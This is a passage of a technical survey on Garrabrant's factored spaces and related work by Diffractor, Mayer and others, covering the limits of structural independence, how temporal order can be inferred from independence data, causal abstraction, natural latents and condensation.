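Factored spaces cannot match the independence pattern of two fair coins and their XOR. Suppose variables X, Y and Z on some factored space had exactly this pattern. They would be pairwise independent, so by Composition Z would be structurally independent of (X,Y), which the pattern excludes. Adding hidden factors does not help, because Composition holds for any number of factors.

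An agent can still represent the distribution by picking two of the three variables as factors and defining the third as their XOR. The model then contains only one of the three independences, and the agent has to calculate with the probabilities to verify the other two. Any of the three pairs can serve as the factors, and the probabilities give no reason to prefer one pair over another.

Garrabrant acknowledges that factored sets offer no reasonable way to think about a uniform distribution on four elements. He expects such distributions to be common when an agent assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet settled. For instance, an agent that has not worked out the last two binary digits of a long calculation may give each of the four possibilities probability 1/4.

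### Coincidence or symmetry

Whether this limitation is a defect depends on where exact probabilities come from. An agent does well to ignore independences that rest on accidental probabilities. But some probabilities are not accidental. The key of a one-time pad is fair because someone made it fair, and dice are nearly fair because their faces are alike.

In comments on his 2021 theory, Garrabrant proposed handling these cases with symmetric factored sets, which add symmetries that every distribution in the model must respect. One of the two kinds he described swaps values within a factor. If swapping 0 and 1 for the key must leave the distribution unchanged, the key is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The encrypted bit is then independent of the message in every distribution the model allows, so the independence is not a coincidence relative to this model.

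The other symmetry swaps entire factors, which forces them to have the same probabilities, as repeated tosses of one coin do. John von Neumann used this symmetry to get a fair result from a biased coin. The coin is tossed twice, and both tosses are repeated if the results match. When they differ, the first toss is equally likely to be heads or tails, because heads–tails and tails–heads have the same probability. Now suppose there are two pairs of tosses, and let A and B be the first toss in each pair. Given that the two tosses in each pair differ, A is independent of A XOR B for every bias of the coin. Yet their histories overlap, because the history of A contains the first pair of tosses and the history of A XOR B contains both pairs. The independence depends on the two tosses in each pair having the same probability of heads. If that probability were 0.7 on the first toss of each pair and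 0.6 on the second, A and B would each be heads with probability about 0.61, and A would no longer be independent of A XOR B.

Garrabrant would keep the two sources of independence separate and continue to use his word "orthogonality" only for disjoint histories. This seems right for an agent, because evidence that the coin has been tampered with should make it drop independences that come from symmetry but not those that come from disjoint histories. However, observed independence is then no longer good evidence of disjoint histories, even when the probabilities are otherwise generic. The fundamental theorem would also need a new version, which Garrabrant thought possible but did not prove. *Finite Factored Sets*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong from 2021 to 2025, lists no title about symmetric factored sets, so the idea seems to have remained a sketch.

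### Infinitely many worlds

The theory so far assumes that Ω is finite, so it doesn't cover real-valued quantities, such as the energies of gas particles, or infinite sequences of coin tosses. Garrabrant gave two examples of what can go wrong with infinitely many tosses.

In one counterexample, which uses an infinite sequence of coin tosses, X is whether every toss comes up tails and Y is whether every toss comes up heads. Each variable depends on all the tosses, so their histories overlap completely. But no assignment of biases gives both events positive probability, because all tails requires the probability of heads to approach zero along the sequence and all heads requires it to approach one. At least one of the variables is therefore constant with probability one in every factorizing distribution. This makes X and Y independent despite their overlapping histories, so the fundamental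 theorem fails.

In the other example, the variable is whether heads comes up infinitely often. We can discard any finite set of factors (tosses) and the rest still determine the variable, so there is no smallest set of factors that determines it.

Diffractor's *Countably Factored Spaces* removes both examples by restricting the variables. Ω must be a compact metrizable space, such as a finite set, a closed interval or the set of all infinite sequences of tosses. Variables must be continuous, so nearby worlds have nearby values, and events used for conditioning must contain their limit points. Such a space has at most countably many factors that can vary.

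Continuity guarantees that histories exist. Suppose an agent discards factors one after another, and at every stage the remaining ones still determine X. Changing the discarded factors one at a time gives a sequence of worlds with the same value of X. These worlds converge to the one in which all the discarded factors have changed, and by continuity X has the same value there too. So the agent can discard them all at once. Garrabrant's variables are not continuous. For example, a sequence of tosses whose only heads comes very late can be arbitrarily close to the sequence of all tails, but X has different values for the two.

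Requiring variables to be continuous also excludes useful ones. With infinitely many coin tosses, a yes-or-no variable is continuous only if finitely many tosses determine its value, so "heads comes up at some point" is not allowed. If every factor is a closed interval, the only yes-or-no variables allowed are constants, because any other would have to jump somewhere. An agent could then include the temperature of a gas in its model but not whether the gas is hot. The ability to express such coarse descriptions was a main reason to prefer factored spaces to graphs.

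Diffractor proved that structural independence implies probabilistic independence but could not prove the converse. *Countably Factored Spaces* also reports that Filan had separately extended the finite theory, including its fundamental theorem, to countable sets with finitely many factors. This extension covers quantities such as the number of calls a switchboard receives.

### When every observation has probability zero

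Mayer found a subtler problem that arises with only two factors. In a finite space, two factors are independent given an event if the event is a full rectangle. Mayer's example shows that a full rectangle does not guarantee independence when each exact value of the observation has probability zero.

Suppose there are two factors, each a number either between 0 and 1 (low) or between 2 and 3 (high). The possible pairs of numbers fill four unit squares. Mayer defines a continuous observation Z so that each of its values leaves one possible point in each square, and the four points form a rectangle. For one value of Z, they are the points whose coordinates are each 0.5 or 2.375. By the finite rule, the two factors should be independent given Z.

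Their probabilities given Z depend on how much Z stretches or compresses the area around each point. When both factors are uniformly distributed, the four points have weights in the following ratio.

| | Second factor low | Second factor high |
|---|---|---|
| First factor low | 1 | 1 |
| First factor high | 1 | 15/16 |

The second factor is low with probability 1/2 if the first is low, and with probability 16/31 (about 0.516) if the first is high. So the factors are dependent given Z, although every value of Z leaves a rectangle. The example also meets all of Diffractor's restrictions. Diffractor's theorem can therefore hold only when the conditioning event has positive probability, and no exact value of a continuous measurement does.

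Mayer's remedy replaces the geometric condition with a probabilistic one. A set of factors may serve as a history given Z only if those factors are independent of the rest given Z under every factorizing distribution. With this condition, a smallest history exists only if one ignores differences that have probability zero. In the example, one can pick any single value of Z and declare that the history of the first factor is {1} at that value and {1, 2} at all others, because a change at one value has probability zero and affects no conditional independence. Intersecting all these candidates would leave {1} everywhere, which is wrong.

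Using that convention, Mayer proved the fundamental theorem for finitely many factors of any measurable kind in 2023, and then developed the general theory in *A Theory of Structural Independence*. The theory starts from a family of independent background variables on a probability space. The history of X given Z is a random set of background-variable indices, which can differ from world to world. For the alarm that needs both a burglary and an earthquake, the history of the burglary given the alarm is {1, 2} with probability 0.99, when the alarm is silent, and empty with probability 0.01, when it rings. The theorem is that the histories of X and Y given Z are disjoint with probability one exactly when X ⊥ Y | Z holds in every distribution that keeps the background variables independent and gives probability zero to everything that had probability zero originally.

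Ignoring events of probability zero also resolves Garrabrant's examples with infinitely many tosses. Once the biases are given, at least one of "all heads" and "all tails" has probability zero, and a variable that is constant with probability one has an empty history. Whether heads comes up infinitely often is also constant with probability one, by Kolmogorov's zero–one law. Unlike Diffractor, Mayer does not need continuity, so an agent can again ask whether the gas is hot. But the theorem does not provide a method for calculating histories, because it covers all measurable functions, and some of them have no finite description. Which functions allow a practical calculation is a separate question.

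The convention also weakens an advantage of finite factored spaces for Emmy, which is that histories exist even given an action she is certain not to take. If there are finitely many actions, she can keep these histories by defining them with a reference distribution that gives every action positive probability. The theorem still applies to her actual beliefs, which give some actions probability zero. But if she is choosing how far to turn a steering wheel, every reference distribution gives probability zero to all but countably many positions. The history given any one of these zero-probability positions can be changed arbitrarily without affecting the theorem.

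## Recovering time from independence

The third requirement for Emmy's model was an order in time. Independence data can sometimes determine which of two variables came first, even though the data contain no dates. With factored spaces, two variables can be enough. But the inference rests on assumptions that are easy to violate, and the resulting order can differ from the chronological order of events.

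### How far graphs get

Mayer outlines the classical method of causal discovery. One lists every CI statement that holds among the chosen variables, then finds every DAG whose d-separations are exactly those statements. DAGs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. For example, the 543 DAGs on four variables fall into 185 classes, one for each pattern counted earlier.

Some classes have only one member, such as the class containing the burglar alarm model with the neighbour's call. Burglary and earthquake are independent but become dependent given the alarm, so the arrows from both point to the alarm. The remaining arrow must run from the alarm to the call. If it ran the other way, the call would be independent of burglary, which is false. An agent can therefore work out without a clock that the alarm came after the burglary and the call after the alarm. It has to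 assume faithfulness and that no hidden variable affects two of these events.

If two variables X and Y are dependent, their joint distribution doesn't determine whether the arrow is X → Y or Y → X, because any joint distribution factorizes both as P(x) P(y | x) and as P(y) P(x | y). A hidden common cause would fit as well. Garrabrant can infer more about the direction by also running independence tests on other variables, such as whether X and Y are equal.

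### Structural time

In a factored space, X comes before Y in structural time if its history h(X) is a subset of h(Y). It comes strictly before Y if h(Y) also contains a factor that h(X) does not. If burglary is factor 1 and earthquake is factor 2, the alarm's history is {1, 2}, so burglary comes strictly before the alarm. Neither burglary nor earthquake comes before the other. The XOR of two coins and their AND have the same history, so each comes before the other, but not strictly.

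Structural time agrees with the arrows of a DAG. In the factored space built from a DAG, a node's history consists of its own factors and those of its ancestors. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that one node comes strictly before another exactly when it is that node's ancestor. Structural time also orders functions of the nodes, which do not appear in the graph.

Structural independence alone is enough to define the order. X comes before Y exactly when every variable that is structurally independent of Y is also structurally independent of X. The proof has two parts:

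1. Suppose h(X) ⊆ h(Y), and let Z be structurally independent of Y. Then h(Z) shares no factor with h(Y), so it shares none with h(X) either.
2. Suppose instead that h(X) contains a factor i that h(Y) does not. The background variable Uᵢ has the history {i}. It is structurally independent of Y but not of X, so the condition fails.

Garrabrant considers this interpretation of time natural even outside the theory of factored sets. However, the second part of the proof may need a variable that the agent cannot observe. Suppose X and Y are two noisy readings of a hidden coin, each with its own source of error. Each reading's history contains a factor that the other's lacks, so neither reading comes before the other. But no non-constant function of the two readings is structurally independent of either one. An agent that tested only observable variables would find no exception in either direction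 and would wrongly conclude that each reading comes before the other.

### Two variables and their exclusive or

Suppose one station sends bits to another and both log them, but the logs do not show which station was the sender. Let X be the sent bit, which is 1 with probability 0.3. Let N be 1 if noise flips the bit, which happens with probability 0.1, independently of X. The received bit is Y = X XOR N. The agent cannot see N, but it can calculate V = X XOR Y, which is 1 when the logs disagree.

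| X | Y | V | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |

X and V are independent. Both are 1 with probability 0.03, which is 0.3 × 0.1, and the other combinations factor in the same way. Y and V are dependent, because both are 1 with probability 0.07, but the product of their separate probabilities is 0.34 × 0.1 = 0.034. So the logs differ on 10% of bits regardless of what the sender logged, but on 21% of the bits the receiver logged as 1 and 5% of those it logged as 0.

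Garrabrant shows that X comes strictly before Y in every factored space model where X and V are structurally independent and V varies:

1. By structural independence, h(X) and h(V) share no factor.
2. Y and V together determine X, since X = Y XOR V. Every factor in h(X) is therefore in h(Y) or h(V). By step 1 it is not in h(V), so h(X) ⊆ h(Y).
3. X and Y together determine V, so every factor in h(V) is in h(X) or h(Y). By step 2, h(V) ⊆ h(Y).
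4. V varies, so h(V) contains at least one factor. That factor is in h(Y) but not in h(X), so X comes strictly before Y.

These steps do not use the dependence between Y and V. But if Y were also structurally independent of V, the same steps would put Y strictly before X, and no model could satisfy both orderings.

The inference needs these assumptions:

- The observations come from a factored space model. This assumption costs nothing by itself, because every distribution has one.
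- Nobody has filtered the data. If someone had deleted records according to the values of X and Y, the deletions could have produced the independence.
- X and V are exactly independent. Data can only support this approximately. If the logs disagreed on 10% of the sent zeros and 11% of the sent ones, it would take about 17,000 bits for the difference to reach two standard errors.
- The independence of X and V is structural.

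The conclusion that X comes first depends mostly on the last assumption, because a model in which Y comes first can produce the same table. Let Y be 1 with probability 0.34, and let X be 1 with probability 0.794 when Y = 1 and 0.045 when Y = 0. In this model, X and V are independent only because the three probabilities happen to have the right values. If the first rises to 0.4 and the other two stay the same, the logs disagree on 13% of the bits where X is 0 and 8% of those where X is 1. An agent that rejects this model assumes that nobody tuned the probabilities. This is the faithfulness assumption, extended from the listed variables to all functions of them.

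The assumption fails if the sender uses zeros and ones equally often. Both logs are then half ones, and V is independent of each. More generally, if two binary variables are each 1 half the time, whether they differ is independent of each variable. For example, let X be whether a person is taller than the median and Y whether the person is older than the median. Each is independent of whether the two answers differ. An agent that tested only X would conclude that height comes before age. If it also tested Y, it would conclude that age comes before height as well, and could infer from the contradiction that at least one of the independences is not structural.

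Small changes to the mechanism can also remove the independence. Suppose the sender's log is a copy with 5% of its bits wrong. The logs then disagree on 19% of the bits where the copy has a 1 and 12% of those where it has a 0. The agent can no longer conclude that the sender's log comes first, and it doesn't come first in structural time, because the copying errors never reach the receiver. If instead the noise flips ones more often than zeros, the sent bit still comes first, but X and V are dependent, so the test cannot reveal the order.

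Testing functions of variables is older than factored sets. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2017 method by Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens that uses such tests to find causes, but only for two binary variables.

### Orthogonality databases

Garrabrant states the general problem using an orthogonality database, which consists of two lists of triples (X, Y, Z) of variables on a set of observations Ω. X and Y must be structurally independent given Z for every triple on the first list, and must not be for any triple on the second. A factored space with a function from its worlds to Ω models the database if it satisfies every entry. The database implies that X comes before Y if X is strictly before Y in every such model.

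The two-variable argument needs only one entry on each list. The first is that X and V are independent, and the second is that V is not independent of itself, which means that V varies. New entries can rule out models but never add any, so they cannot overturn a conclusion. If the entries contradict each other, no model exists and the database trivially implies every order. An agent should therefore check that a model exists before relying on a conclusion.

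Garrabrant's second example adds a third bit, Z. We can suppose that the receiving station forwards Y over another noisy line to a third station, which logs Z. The database contains the following entries:

- Independent: X and V; X and Z given Y; V and Z given Y.
- Not independent: X and Z; V and Z; Z and itself given Y, which means that Y does not determine Z.

The only CI statement about X, Y and Z alone is X ⊥ Z | Y, which fits the chain from X to Z, the reversed chain and the fork, so DAG methods fix no arrow. But the database implies that X comes before Y and Y before Z. Garrabrant's proof is long, but a shorter argument also works:

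1. As before, X comes strictly before Y, and h(Y) is the union of h(X) and h(V).
2. Given Y, X and V determine each other. All the factors in h(Y) then form a single block, just as two coins do when we learn that they match. This block is the history of X given Y.
3. X and Z are independent given Y, so the history of Z given Y contains no factor from h(Y). Z is therefore a function of Y and factors outside h(Y).
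4. X and Z are dependent, so for some values of those outside factors, changing Y changes Z. Each factor in h(Y) can change Y by itself in some world, and can therefore change Z. So h(Y) ⊆ h(Z).
5. Y does not determine Z, so at least one outside factor can also change Z, and Y comes strictly before Z.

Garrabrant constructs a model with twelve worlds to show that the entries are consistent. A reader's comment on the forum version of *Finite Factored Sets* gives a simpler model, whose worlds are the eight three-bit strings and whose factors are X, V and whether Y equals Z.

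Garrabrant left open in 2021 whether an algorithm can decide if any given database implies a given order, and no answer appears to have been published since. A search through larger and larger models will eventually find a counterexample if the order does not follow, but it will never end if the order does follow, unless someone proves a limit on the size of the models it has to cover. Li's undecidability proof for CI statements does not answer the question, because it uses variables that violate Composition. As with CI statements, a finite table of answers exists for any fixed Ω, even if nobody knows how to work out its entries.

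### A causal direction from a sum

Mayer extends the two-variable argument to structural causal models, in which each observed variable is a function of its parents and its own background variable, and the background variables are independent. If V₁ and V₂ are real-valued variables in an unknown model of this kind, and V₁ is structurally independent of V₁ + V₂, then V₁ is an ancestor of V₂. If the model contains no other observed variables, V₁ is also a parent of V₂.

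The proof first shows that h(V₁) ⊆ h(V₂). Subtracting V₂ from the sum gives V₁, so each factor in h(V₁) is in the history of the sum or in h(V₂). V₁ and the sum are structurally independent, so their histories share no factors, and every factor in h(V₁) must be in h(V₂). This step works for any group operation, including XOR. The second step shows that a directed path runs from V₁ to V₂ if V₁ depends on its own background variable U₁. In that case, U₁ is in h(V₁) and therefore also in h(V₂). U₁ can affect V₂ only through V₁, so the path must exist.

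The heating system from the discussion of faithfulness is an example. If outdoor temperature is X and the heating responds with H = −X + M, then X + H = M, which is independent of X. X is therefore an ancestor of H. If the heating responded with −0.9X + M instead, X + H would depend on X, so the agent would have to test 0.9X + H. In practice, it would have to search for a suitable function.

Normal distributions cause the same problem here as fair coins did for the XOR. If X and M are normal with variance 1, then X + H/2 is independent of H, and the same reasoning implies that the heating is an ancestor of the weather. This second independence is a coincidence because the factor 1/2 depends on the variances. However, we cannot tell from the data alone which of the two independences is structural.

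The second step of the proof also fails if V₁ has no noise of its own. Suppose a display shows the outdoor temperature exactly, but the heating responds only to the temperature and not to the display. The display's history lies inside the heating's history and the display passes the independence test, even though it has no effect on the heating. Mayer calls the whole example a toy setting and hopes that further work will produce more like it.

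### Does the order deserve the name of time?

Rohin Shah compares histories to light cones in his summary of the theory for the Alignment Newsletter. In physics, if one event causes another, the cause's past light cone is a subset of the effect's. Shah thinks the best argument for treating the order as causal is that it supports causal inference from observed data. So far there are few worked examples of such inference, which limits the strength of this argument.

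Structural order can also differ from clock order. Suppose one clerk opens ten envelopes on Monday, and another opens three of the same envelopes on Tuesday. The second clerk's knowledge depends on only three of the ten numbers inside, so it comes strictly before the first clerk's in structural time. One could reply that the theory orders facts about the numbers, and that the acts of opening the envelopes are separate variables. But if each clerk sometimes misreads a number, each history contains errors that the other lacks, so neither clerk's knowledge comes before the other's.

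If X comes before Y, any set of factors large enough to guarantee the value of Y also guarantees the value of X. Garrabrant and colleagues justify the name with a stronger claim, that if we learn the factors one at a time, we always learn X before Y or at the same time. This isn't true of every outcome. Suppose X is the XOR of two coins and Y is the AND of those coins and a third, so X comes strictly before Y. If we first learn that one of the two shared coins is 0, we know that Y is 0, but X could still be either value.

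In an interview with Filan, Garrabrant discusses Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of what a person will choose. If the forecast is always right, Garrabrant treats the forecast and the choice as a single variable at one point in "logical time", although the forecast comes first in physical time.

The mechanism alone does not set the direction either. In the example of the two stations, anyone who knows X and Y can recover X and N, and vice versa. X and N come first because they are independent of each other, while X and Y are not. Structural time therefore orders variables by their dependence on independent sources. It matches clock time when later events add their own randomness and preserve the effects of earlier randomness, but events do not always do this.

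### Noise, rarity and intervention

Some may object that factored spaces merely restate structural causal models with their noise variables written out. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves compare their background variables to the ones in such models. Mayer replies that structural causal models previously had no counterpart of d-separation, and that histories provide one that works for any function of the variables. Without this counterpart, an agent could write down the noise in the two stations' messages but would have no general rule for deciding which independences to treat as structural.

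In the interview, Garrabrant tells Filan that his deeper difference from Pearl is that he sees nothing real in a variable beyond the information it contains. If X and X′ are exact copies, he thinks it makes no sense to ask which one Y responds to. This view suits an agent that has not settled on its variables. But the question matters to someone who can tamper with one of the copies. In the temperature display example, changing the displayed number would not affect the heating.

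Another objection is that useful independences may be rare. Garrabrant concedes that if a random function maps many hidden worlds to a few observations, there will probably be only trivial structural independences. Two variables have disjoint histories only if each factor is irrelevant to at least one of them. The probability that a random yes-or-no function of five binary factors does not depend on a given factor is 1 in 65,536. Real mechanisms are not random functions, and many quantities depend on only a few nearby causes. But an agent that observes only coarse summaries of a large system may still find no useful independences.

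Garrabrant suggests that an agent might then infer time directly from the probabilities. Three binary factors have three free probabilities, while an arbitrary distribution over eight observations has seven. The factors can therefore produce only a small part of the space of distributions, and the position of that part may reveal something about the factors even if no independence holds. He does not give a method.

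Factored spaces also lack an agreed counterpart of intervention. In Pearl's theory, forcing a variable to a value cuts the arrows into it and leaves its causes unchanged, so overwriting a received bit with 1 does not change the sent bit. In a factored space we can change the value of a factor, but the received bit Y is not a factor. If X and N are both 0, changing either one makes Y equal 1, and structural time does not favour changing N, because X and N both come strictly before Y. Garrabrant calls a variable counterfactable if its value fixes every factor in its history, which rules out this ambiguity, but Y does not meet that condition. A space built from a DAG does identify which factors to change, because each factor belongs to a node and we can override only those that belong to Y.

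## Coarse and fine descriptions in one model

The same ambiguity arises when an agent acts on a coarse variable. To make two heaters average 3 kilowatts, a caretaker can set them to 2 and 4 or to 6 and 0. Average output is a useful variable for her only if this choice doesn't affect the other coarse variables she cares about, such as the average warmth of the rooms. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise by relating two separate causal models, one fine and one coarse.

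### Two models and a map

Suppose each kilowatt from the first heater warms room 1 by 0.7 degrees and room 2 by 0.3, and each kilowatt from the second warms them by 0.4 and 0.6. Outputs of 2 and 4 kilowatts warm each room by 3 degrees. Outputs of 6 and 0 kilowatts warm them by 4.2 and 1.8 degrees, for an average of 3 again. Every kilowatt adds one degree in total across the two rooms, so the average warming in degrees always equals the average output in kilowatts, and a coarse model with only these two averages is correct.

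Suppose a draught near the second heater cuts its effect on room 2 to 0.4 degrees per kilowatt. The settings 2 and 4 then warm the rooms by 2.6 degrees on average, while 6 and 0 still warm them by 3. No coarse model can predict the effect of an average output of 3, because the effect now depends on how the output is split between the heaters.

The general condition comes from a 2017 definition by Paul Rubenstein and colleagues, which Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, review and then tighten. Let τ be a function from fine states to coarse states, and let ω be a function from interventions on the fine model to interventions on the coarse one. For every allowed fine intervention i, the models must satisfy

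τ(fine outcome under i) = coarse outcome under ω(i).

Intervening and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then intervening. If the models include noise, both results are probability distributions.

Whether a coarse model passes the test depends on which interventions are allowed. Beckers and Halpern describe an election with 99 voters in three groups, where a campaign can run one, both or neither of two advertisements. The coarse model keeps only the advertisements, each group's total and the winner. It passes the test if the campaign can intervene only on the advertisements. If someone could also fix voter 3's vote, it is unclear which coarse intervention this would correspond to.

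Beckers and Halpern consider the 2017 definition too permissive, because a convenient choice of probabilities, or of ω, can hide real differences between the models. They expect a stricter version, constructive abstraction, to be the most useful. In a constructive abstraction, each fine variable belongs to at most one coarse variable. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) still treats this as "perhaps the paradigmatic" notion, but it excludes some ordinary summaries. For example, a constructive abstraction cannot contain both the average output of the two heaters and the difference between their outputs, because each depends on both heaters. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives further examples of abstractions that satisfy a strong consistency condition without dividing up the fine variables in this way.

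Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, get around the restriction by first translating the fine model into new variables, such as the average and the difference, and then grouping those. They want to explain neural networks, in which a concept is often spread over many overlapping units. One of their examples is a small network that computes the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. It has three hidden variables:

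- x₁ − x₂, or 0 if that is negative
- x₂ − x₁, or 0 if that is negative
- x₁ + x₂.

The network's output is half the total of its three hidden variables. In the coarse model, a single bit records whether x₁ is at least x₂, and the output is whichever number the bit selects. Geiger and colleagues present the coarse model as a constructive abstraction of the network, but it passes the test only if nobody intervenes on the bit. Suppose the network's inputs are 1 and 2, and the first two hidden variables are forced to 5 and 0, their values for the inputs 9 and 4. The network then outputs (5 + 0 + 3)/2 = 4. With the same inputs, forcing the bit to "the first is larger" makes the coarse model output 1. The two models agree on every input when nobody intervenes, but they compute the answer differently.

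Requiring exact agreement under every intervention is strict, so Geiger and colleagues also define a graded version that measures how close the two sides of the condition are, for example on average over a chosen distribution of interventions. They also point out that grouping variables generally creates cycles, so the coarse version of a DAG is often not a DAG. Suppose Ann writes to Bob, he replies, and she writes again. If we merge all of Ann's letters into one variable, that variable both affects Bob's letter and depends on it.

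### Both levels in one space

Causal abstraction keeps the coarse and fine levels separate. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that this is because no single graph can be a perfect map of variables at both levels. In a factored space, conditional independence statements can relate the levels directly, because variables at both levels are functions on Ω.

For example, let the heater settings X₁ and X₂ be separate factors, and let further factors produce random errors in the warmth of the rooms. In the house without the draught,

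average warming ⊥ (X₁,X₂) | average output.

This is structural because, given the average output, the average warming depends only on the errors. In the draughty house, the histories overlap because the individual settings still matter. So a single conditional independence statement distinguishes the good coarse model from the bad one.

However, the statement covers only the heater settings that occur in Ω. If a single dial always sets both heaters to the same output, the average output determines both settings, and the CI statement holds even in the draughty house. It therefore doesn't show what will happen when the caretaker gains separate control of the heaters. Causal abstraction does better here because the modeller has to list the interventions.

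The main thing missing from a factored space is a rule for choosing coarse variables. In the earlier example of two coins, their mean and a noisy reading of the mean, the mean has no special status among the 4,140 variables on the space until we decide to predict the reading. Two states of the coins can then share a label if they give the same probabilities for the reading, which produces the labels 0, 1/2 and 1. These are the values of the mean, which is the coarsest function of the coins that makes the coins irrelevant to the reading once we know its value. For a device that reads only the first coin, the same rule would pick out the first coin.

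### What two parts of the world share

In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell propose a criterion that doesn't require choosing a target. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the dependence between the observables with a latent variable, but the two latents may be quite different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

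Their answer combines two conditions on a latent Λ:

- Mediation: X₁ ⊥ X₂ | Λ. The latent explains all of the dependence between the observables.
- Redundancy: Λ ⊥ Λ | X₁ and Λ ⊥ Λ | X₂. Each observable determines the latent by itself.

A latent that satisfies both is a natural latent. The thermometers from the discussion of Intersection are an exact example. On cold days each shows 1 or 2 at random, and on warm days 3 or 4.

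| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of day | yes | yes |
| First thermometer's reading | yes | no |
| Kind of day and an unrelated coin toss | yes | no |
| A constant | no | yes |

Each of the three latents that mediate determines the kind of day. In general, any latent M that satisfies mediation determines any latent R that satisfies redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, but the separoid axioms give a shorter proof:

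1. By mediation, X₁ ⊥ X₂ | M.
2. R is a function of X₁, so R ⊥ X₂ | M.
3. R is also a function of X₂, so R ⊥ R | M, which means that M determines R.

A natural latent is therefore unique up to renaming its values. If Λ and Λ′ are both natural latents, each satisfies both conditions, so each determines the other.

The theorem also guarantees that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob might use to explain the dependence. Only a natural latent guarantees this, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent. Both trivially satisfy mediation, so Alice's latent has to be a function of each for the guarantee to hold.

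The Gács–Körner common information K is the most detailed variable that X₁ and X₂ each determine, so it always satisfies redundancy. If an exact natural latent Λ exists, K determines it, because Λ is a function of each observable. By the theorem, Λ also determines K. The two are therefore equivalent, and an exact natural latent exists only if X₁ ⊥ X₂ | K.

A K that varies is a counterexample to Intersection, as discussed earlier. When K is also a natural latent, K and the two observables have the same independence pattern as three copies of a coin. Imsets and factored spaces can represent this pattern, but no DAG can. In the thermometer example, a factored space needs one factor for the kind of day and one for each thermometer's random choice.

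### When the sharing is only approximate

One rare misreading was enough to reduce K to a constant, so the exact theorem would seldom apply to real data. Fortunately, the result survives small errors, unlike Intersection. Let the mediation error be I(X₁;X₂ | M), and let the redundancy errors be H(R | X₁) and H(R | X₂), the uncertainty about R that remains after seeing each observable. To bound the uncertainty that M leaves about R, start from

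H(R | M) = I(R;X₁ | M) + H(R | X₁,M).

The last term is at most H(R | X₁). For the other term, adding X₂ to R cannot reduce the information, so

I(R;X₁ | M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂ | M) + I(R;X₁ | X₂,M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂ | M) + H(R | X₂).

H(R | M) is at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors. This is Wentworth and Lorell's bound, ε_med + 2ε_red, with the redundancy errors kept separate.

Suppose cold and warm days are equally common, and the first thermometer shows 3 on one cold day in a thousand. The kind of day still satisfies mediation exactly. The second thermometer still determines the kind of day, and the first leaves only about 0.005 bits of uncertainty about it. So any latent that explains the dependence between the thermometers determines the kind of day to within 0.005 bits.

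In a larger example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin whose probability of heads is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails was more common, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias should approximately determine the median. The bound with a single ε_red is 0.12 bits. Because the first batch determines its own median exactly, keeping the errors separate lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

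But the median is far from a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, mostly about the exact bias, and the median accounts for less than one bit. A more detailed summary would give the quarter, or the tenth, of the range from 0 to 1 that contains the first batch's proportion of heads. The figures below rely on a normal approximation.

| Parts of the range | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
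|---|---|---|
| 2 (the median) | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 1.0 |

Finer summaries explain more of the dependence but are harder to recover from the other batch. Longer batches do not help much. With batches a hundred times as long, a division into 100 parts has about the same two errors as the division into tenths here, because the longer batches share finer detail about the bias. The bias itself has no mediation error, but its redundancy error is infinite, since no finite number of flips determines a real number.

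Wentworth and Lorell's informal examples of natural latents include the bias of a die and the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. They argue that separate chunks of the gas yield nearly the same estimate of the temperature and are nearly independent given it. But if the temperature can take any value, nearly equal estimates don't guarantee a small redundancy error. If the die comes from a bag with a few known types, however, its type is an excellent natural latent, because a long enough batch of rolls identifies the type with near certainty.

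Wentworth and Lorell also mention that many distributions have no natural latent, even approximately, and that the error bound they prove gets worse as the number of observables grows. They recommend grouping observables, for example treating 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that every observable determines. But most concepts apply only to some parts of the world. Sam Eisenstat, who also co-authored the work on factored spaces, developed condensation to cover these concepts. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it using the example of notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the aim is to keep the pile small.

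Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, set out Eisenstat's definitions. There is one latent Y_S for each nonempty group S of observables, though many of these latents may be constant. The latents whose groups contain an observable must together determine that observable. The conditioned score for a question about a set T of observables is the sum of

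H(Y_S | the latents of all larger groups that contain S)

over all groups S that overlap T. The score can never be lower than the entropy of the observables in T. In a perfect condensation it equals that entropy for every T.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin chooses the topic, animals or tools, and each of three words then takes one of two values for that topic, such as "cat" or "dog" for animals. The table compares three ways of storing this information. The first stores each word separately. The other two also store the topic as a latent, one for all three words and the other for only words 2 and 3.

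| Question about | Entropy (bits) | Words only | Topic for all three | Topic for 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the middle arrangement is perfect. The others make the clerk read the topic more than once.

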